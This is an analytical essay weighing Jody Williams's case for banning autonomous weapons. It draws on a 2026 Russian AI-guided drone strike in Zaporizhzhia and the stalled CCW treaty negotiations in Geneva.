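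On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators say it flew in a group of about six, none of which sent any radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and each carried an Nvidia minicomputer. Because the computer wasn't encrypted, the investigators could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code listing the kinds of objects it would attack. They believe an operator chose the gas station and the drone then looked for a propane tank by itself.

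Most of this comes from one side in the war, and the reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones but not of the one that killed the three people. Still, Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, and a drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would not need a list of targets. NPR's general statement in November that people still control the weapons in Ukraine doesn't address this evidence. The attack probably involved an autonomous weapon, though not one that targeted people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building and blew up before reaching the tank.

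On this record, Williams's forecasts look fairly accurate. The 2019 Berlin warning gave a date of 2022 or 2023. If Kokhanovskyy is right, that was only a year or two too early, and much closer than the decades the laureates had expected. But her October 2015 claim that no military had fielded such weapons was too broad. Six months later she acknowledged to Firstpost that autonomous missile defenses existed, and that a person couldn't react quickly enough to a barrage. She answered "It would depend" when the interviewer asked whether defensive use was legitimate.

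### Hackers, buyers and police

"If they can be built, they can be hacked," Williams told Firstpost. She imagined someone taking over a swarm's central program and redirecting the jets. A hacker couldn't have redirected the Zaporizhzhia drones by radio in flight, because they had no antennas. Deceiving them looks easier. LB.ua's Ukrainian article *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop development", 2026) discusses using dummy targets against AI guidance. Georgetown readers had already read about this danger, called spoofing. It could hurt civilians as well as waste drones, since software that mistakes a dummy for a propane tank may mistake other things for one too. A large swarm whose members communicate with one another would be more exposed to the hijacking Williams described.

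Williams's prediction that the weapons would spread has the best support. In 2016 she said that 40 nations already had lethal drones and that autonomous weapons would follow the same path. The Nvidia module in Russia's Molniya drone is a civilian product costing a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers do, and the company says it can't track each one. Ukrainian intelligence found another module in a Russian cruise missile, with markings from March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, stresses that Russia built the drone while struggling in the AI race. In 2016 Williams had described a "huge technological divide" between the countries able to build such weapons and the rest. That divide now looks much narrower, which makes her warning more urgent but also makes a ban harder to enforce,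 since no treaty will keep robotics computers off the market.

She also expects the weapons to spread from armies to police and border forces. In VICE, she cites a 2015 North Dakota law that let police arm drones with tasers, tear gas, pepper spray and rubber bullets, and asks, "What will come next?" The law is decent evidence that police will arm drones if legislators let them, but it covered "less than lethal" weapons and is weak evidence about autonomous ones. In the later Georgetown article, she worries that authoritarian governments would use autonomous weapons against protesters. That is a serious danger, because rulers have sometimes fallen when their own soldiers refused to shoot into a crowd, and a machine wouldn't refuse. But the laws of war don't govern ordinary policing, so a treaty that only restricted how armies fight wouldn't cover this use. A ban on production, which the campaign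 first demanded, would cover it.

### "Inevitable"

Williams often hears that nobody can stop these weapons. In her 2015 editorial for the second CCW meeting, she calls the word "inevitable" disempowering, because people who believe it see no point in objecting. She replies that the weapons will be inevitable only if everyone who thinks them wrong does nothing. She has a point about the word's effect, and LB.ua's headline suggests that people still use it. But the weapons could be inevitable even if saying so discourages people, so she needs some reason to think that governments would hold back.

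In her October 2015 statement, Williams argues that no army needed autonomous weapons when no army had them. Once one army fields them, its rivals need them to keep up, and that need then seems to justify the weapons. Williams uses the term "military necessity" loosely, to mean a military need. In the laws of war, the principle permits the force an army needs to achieve a legitimate military purpose, provided that no other rule forbids it, so an army couldn't plead necessity to escape a treaty ban.

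That describes an arms race well, but the war in Ukraine suggests that an army can have reason to want autonomous weapons even if its enemy has none. Both armies jam the radio links between ordinary drones and their operators, and a drone that doesn't need a link can't be stopped that way. Remotely piloted drones and jammers created this need, and a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't remove it.

Williams thinks the real motives for developing autonomous weapons are money and power. In VICE, she writes that billions of dollars in contracts lead the arms industry to push for still more, and that the true "need" is "continued global military superiority and dominance". She doesn't say how much of the money went to autonomous weapons. Recent events give her some support. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced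 initiatives to speed military adoption of drones and AI, while Congress considers some safeguards. In Ukraine, Mykhailo Fedorov lost his job as defense minister in July 2026 and by September was launching an "Army of Robots". *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) describes it as a mix of investment, production and research. This resembles the relationship between officials and contractors that Williams criticizes. But dominance is a poor explanation of Ukraine's motives, because Ukraine is trying to survive an invasion.

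### The case for building them

The simplest argument for autonomous weapons is that they will replace people on the battlefield, as Fedorov says his robots will. The Washington Post's *Robots could eventually replace soldiers in warfare* (2016) predicted that armies would call it a moral duty to send a robot instead of a person. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who favors a ban, grants in *Piecemeal Arguments Against Banning Killer Robots* that saving one's own troops is a real ethical benefit, though he thinks the argument misses the central point.

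Williams answers that wars will be more frequent if they kill fewer of an army's own soldiers. If machines cut an army's deaths per war by 80 percent, its government would have to fight five times as many wars to lose as many soldiers as before. But a much smaller increase could still do more harm than good overall, because civilians and enemy soldiers would still die in each war. Her answer applies only to governments that choose to go to war. For a country that has been invaded, saving its soldiers' lives is a clear benefit.

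Speed is another advantage. If one side's drones fire the moment they detect an enemy and the other side's wait several seconds for a person to approve, the faster side will usually win. An army that builds such weapons early also gets more practice with them. Williams's swarm scenario is a partial reply, since an advantage for whoever shoots first gives both sides a reason to shoot early in a crisis. That makes the weapons dangerous for everyone, but it doesn't give any one government a reason to accept being slower.

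The weapons might also prevent wars. A country with thousands of cheap drones that no enemy can jam would be hard to invade, and its threat to use them would be believable because it would lose few of its own people by doing so. Williams doesn't discuss deterrence in these articles and interviews. Her point about secrecy would support her case here, because a weapon deters only if the enemy has a good idea of what it can do, and governments can't easily demonstrate software they want to hide.

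The hardest problem for Williams is how to get governments to hold back while their rivals build these weapons. Suppose two hostile governments both think it best to have the weapons alone, second best if neither has them, third best if both do, and worst if only the rival does. Each is then better off building them whatever the other does, so both end up with their third choice when they could have had their second. A treaty is the obvious way out, and Williams is right to want one, but it works only if each government can check that the other is complying. She told Firstpost about a South Korean border sentry that could become autonomous at the flick of a switch. Inspectors could count such sentries but still not know how an army would set the switch in wartime. She doesn't explain how a treaty would deal with this, or what a government like Ukraine's should do if its enemy ignores the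 ban.

### Is a ban still preemptive?

In April 2015, Williams wrote that states could prohibit autonomous weapons before anyone used them in conflict, as they had done with blinding lasers. If the reports from Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia are right, it's too late for that. A ban could still come before the weapons are in general use, because both armies still seem to be mostly testing full autonomy rather than using it routinely. But Williams can no longer argue that armies don't need the weapons on the grounds that no army has them, and by her own reasoning fielding them creates the need. Governments would now have to give up weapons that at least two armies have found a use for. The landmine treaty required its members to do the same on a much larger scale.

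## Prohibition or regulation? Williams's replies and the treaty talks

A treaty can make governments give up weapons they already use, but they have to agree to negotiate one first. At the April 2016 meeting in Geneva, opponents of a ban mainly argued that nobody could define the weapons, that a ban was premature, that existing law was enough, and that national reviews would catch any unlawful weapon. Wareham recorded which governments made each objection, and Williams thinks most of them were stalling.

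### Can anyone define the weapon?

Britain told the meeting that "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define." China, India and Russia declined to offer a definition. Williams told Firstpost that such arguments were ploys, because negotiators settle the final definition of a weapon only at the end of talks. She is right about the usual practice. Gro Nystuen, an invited expert, also told the delegates that the final definition comes at the end, and added that some weapons treaties never fully describe what they regulate.

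Britain did have a definition. Its delegation circulated three pages describing a machine that understands what a commander intends and why, and it said that existing highly automated weapons should not be part of the discussion. No weapon in 2016 came close to that description, so a ban on British terms would not have covered any existing weapon. India complained that the definitions on offer were "self-serving", which seems fair. But governments have a reason to care about the wording so early, because they don't know what they would be giving up until they know what a treaty covers.

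Williams's own working definition is based on whether a person decides to fire. It works well for a drone that flies itself but is fired by someone at a screen. It is less clear when a commander launches the ridge drone hours before it fires. Williams presumably means that a person must decide on the particular target, but negotiators would then have to say how specific that decision must be and how long before the attack a person may make it.

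Missile defenses, which she concedes are autonomous, are a harder case for Williams. She suspects that governments denied having any autonomous weapons partly to keep these systems out of a treaty. In *PART II*, the second half of the Georgetown article, she says the treaty she wants would cover weapons that "can target and kill human beings on their own". That would exempt a system that shoots only at missiles, but it might not exempt the same system when it shoots at crewed aircraft.

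Williams's test works better for classifying uses of a weapon than for classifying weapons themselves. The South Korean border sentry, which has a switch for autonomous fire, passes her test with the switch off and fails it with the switch on. A treaty could forbid soldiers to turn the switch on. But to ban the production of autonomous weapons, as the campaign originally wanted, negotiators would have to decide whether factories may build the sentry at all. Many armed drones with a camera and a good computer raise the same question, because a software update could enable them to fire autonomously.

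In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The definition came before treaty negotiations had started, which isn't the order Williams expected. But the United States and Russia still opposed negotiations two months later, which is decent evidence for her suspicion that the definition was never their main concern.

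### Too early to ban

Italy and Switzerland both called a ban "premature" in 2016. France said it was premature even to discuss one, and Russia said the same of more formal talks. Williams had already dismissed this objection as "another diversionary tactic" in her editorial the year before, writing that she didn't have to be a nuclear physicist to see why nuclear weapons should be banned. The comparison supports the moral argument, since a person can object to machines killing people without knowing how the machines work. But it doesn't help much with drafting a treaty, because banning the ridge drone while allowing missile defenses takes some technical knowledge.

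In the Georgetown article, Williams attributes the objection to five countries that were vigorously pursuing more autonomy: the United States, Israel, South Korea, Russia and China. The 2016 record is more mixed. Switzerland, which had called a ban premature, co-sponsored a UN resolution in 2025 that anticipated negotiations. In October 2026 France and Italy joined a group of 50 states asking for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. Governments that only wanted to stall are unlikely to have asked for a deadline. Her charge fits Russia much better, since Russia considered formal talks premature in 2016 and was still refusing to negotiate ten years later.

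Williams cites as a precedent for acting early the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed to before anyone used the weapons on a battlefield. It shows that states can ban a weapon in advance and by consensus. But it covers only lasers built to blind people permanently, and armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. They gave up very little, because they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. Autonomy has many more uses, from beating radio jamming to reacting faster than the enemy, so the laser ban is weak evidence that armies would give it up.

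### Existing law and national reviews

Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey told the 2016 meeting that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient. Williams comes closest to answering them in the Firstpost interview, where she says autonomous weapons couldn't comply with that law and would undo generations of work on it. But if the weapons couldn't comply, existing law would already forbid their use, as the other side says.

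Norway and Brazil gave better answers at the meeting. Norway observed that many core rules presume that a person is making judgments, and Brazil doubted that rules written about human actions apply neatly to machines. The history of landmines suggests another answer. Armies already had a legal duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers when mines were maiming farmers and children, and governments still found it worth banning mines. A ban on a weapon is much easier to apply than a general rule, which leaves people arguing over each use.

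The Dutch position has changed a good deal since 2016, when the Netherlands opposed deploying weapons without meaningful human control but wouldn't support a moratorium. It promised then to review its policy in five years. Since 2024 it has led the drafting of possible treaty elements as chair of the CCW's expert group, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

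Britain also argued that no ban was necessary as long as governments conducted Article 36 reviews, in which they check that a weapon can be used lawfully before approving it. The United States wanted countries to share best practices for these reviews as an "interim step". Williams replies that governments keep their programs secret, so outsiders can't judge whether a review was any good. China, one of the countries she accuses of wanting the weapons, made a similar complaint, calling reviews "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" with a record of failures. India pointed out that not every country conducts them and asked those that do how many weapons they had rejected.

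Secrecy is a strong objection to relying on reviews alone. Unfortunately for Williams, it also makes a ban harder to verify.

### Leaving the room

Williams calls the CCW's consensus rule "dictatorship by one" and wants willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. She told Firstpost that a treaty is only a contract, and that if her house were big enough, she could invite the world's governments to write one in her living room.

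Williams did something similar with landmines. That campaign began in October 1992 and first tried to get the CCW to ban mines by amending its rules on them. In 1996 the CCW's members adopted what Wareham calls a weak amendment. Canada then invited governments to negotiate separately, and by September 1997 they had agreed to ban the use, production, stockpiling and trade of antipersonnel mines. The process was similar for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The CCW failed to act on them in 2006, Norway started separate talks, and the treaty followed in 2008.

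Countries can act before there is a treaty. Williams notes that in earlier campaigns some of them declared moratoria or passed national bans, which built momentum. Belgium, for example, outlawed antipersonnel mines in 1995. For autonomous weapons, she points to the European Parliament, which in April 2019 blocked the use of EU defense money to develop them.

Landmines resemble autonomous weapons more closely than Williams suggests. By her own test, a mine is a crude autonomous weapon, because nobody decides to fire when someone steps on it. Most governments have therefore already banned one weapon that kills without a person choosing the victim. But they did so mainly because mines can't tell a soldier from a child and stay in the ground for decades, and an autonomous drone may do better on both counts.

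Autonomous weapons differ from landmines in serious ways. By the 1990s mines had injured huge numbers of civilians, and campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs. Autonomous weapons have few known victims, and investigators can rarely prove that a machine chose them. A mine is also easy to identify, and a government can show that it has complied with a ban by blowing up its stockpile in front of witnesses. Deleting software would prove much less, because the government could keep a copy. Mines were also an old weapon that several retired American generals were willing to give up, while armies see autonomy as the future.

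The leading military powers are the biggest problem. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. It still had some influence on outsiders, and the United States largely stopped using antipersonnel mines for decades. But the United States sent them to Ukraine in 2024, and Russia has laid enormous numbers there. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations. They had accepted the ban while they felt fairly safe and changed their minds when a neighbor outside the treaty looked likely to attack. Countries near Russia would face the same problem from the first day of a ban on autonomous weapons.

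### From a ban to "prohibit and regulate"

The campaign's newer demand, the two-tier approach, would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting*, Wareham backs such a treaty on behalf of Human Rights Watch and says the time for voluntary measures has passed. Human Rights Watch (2022) proposed prohibiting weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and regulating the others. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants similar prohibitions, including one on systems that people can't adequately understand, predict or control.

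This handles Williams's hard cases better than a single definition does. Missile defenses would be legal but regulated. The border sentry would be illegal if it could shoot people by itself. The Russian drone that apparently searched for a propane tank would be illegal only if it lacked meaningful human control. Otherwise, rules might limit where it could fly and for how long.

The change is smaller than it sounds, since the treaty in the Georgetown article was already about weapons that target and kill people. But the two-tier approach is hard to reconcile with the dignity argument. An autonomous torpedo that sinks a submarine targets a vessel, but it may kill a hundred sailors whom nobody chose individually. If it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, it's hard to see why being inside a submarine should make so much difference. People can usually identify a submarine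 and tell whose it is, so the risk to civilians is low. This is a good reply, but it concerns accuracy rather than dignity.

The two-tier approach addresses much of critics' earlier complaint that the debate was too crude. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, for example, criticizes a "ban or bust" mentality and calls for more nuance about regulation.

Williams has made no known public comment on it. In her March 2021 interview, she said that "we do not need" weapons that target and kill people on their own, according to Common Dreams (2021). That statement is consistent with supporting either a complete ban or a two-tier treaty.

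### What 156 countries voted for

On November 6, 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Austria and 30 other states sponsored it. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1, and in the 2026 vote the number in favor rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

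These numbers make support for a treaty look stronger than it is. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly only notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding two-tier treaty. It asks the CCW's members to finish drafting elements of an "instrument", with a view to negotiating later, and grants that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution didn't reflect the majority's wish to start negotiations urgently. A better measure is the number of countries that want a binding treaty, which the campaign put at 130 in November 2026, with about a dozen opposed.

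### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's members met for their seventh review conference on November 16. Their expert group had spent three years on possible treaty elements, and the number of states ready to negotiate from its draft had grown from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. The 50-state group, led by Ireland, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year.

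On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia opposed talks on binding rules. The American government mostly prefers to let each country impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, which is close to what Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey had said a decade earlier. Russia objected to any negotiations, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow hadn't authorized him to agree to them.

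Russia began by blocking the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates had to spend the whole week in informal session. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but he is specific about the drafts. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the plan had been weakened to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

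Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be legally binding. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, saying both had weakened the text since September, but the objections he describes on the last night came from Russia.

He considers the result a failure, though the wording has moved a little closer to a treaty. In 2016 governments agreed only that they might set up a group to explore "possible recommendations on options". In 2023 they told their experts to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they are supposed to produce the instrument itself. At that rate they could reach a treaty eventually, but each new step still needs Russia's consent, and armies are developing the weapons much faster than the talks are progressing.

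The decision is strong evidence for what Williams says about consensus. A treaty outside the CCW is now a real possibility. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, thinks it depends on whether the next two years produce anything and whether the majority is willing to act. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes him comparing it to Norway's talks on cluster munitions. Willing governments could probably write a stronger treaty in those two years than the CCW will. But Russia wouldn't sign it, and Ukraine would have little reason to give up its autonomous drones while Russia kept building them.
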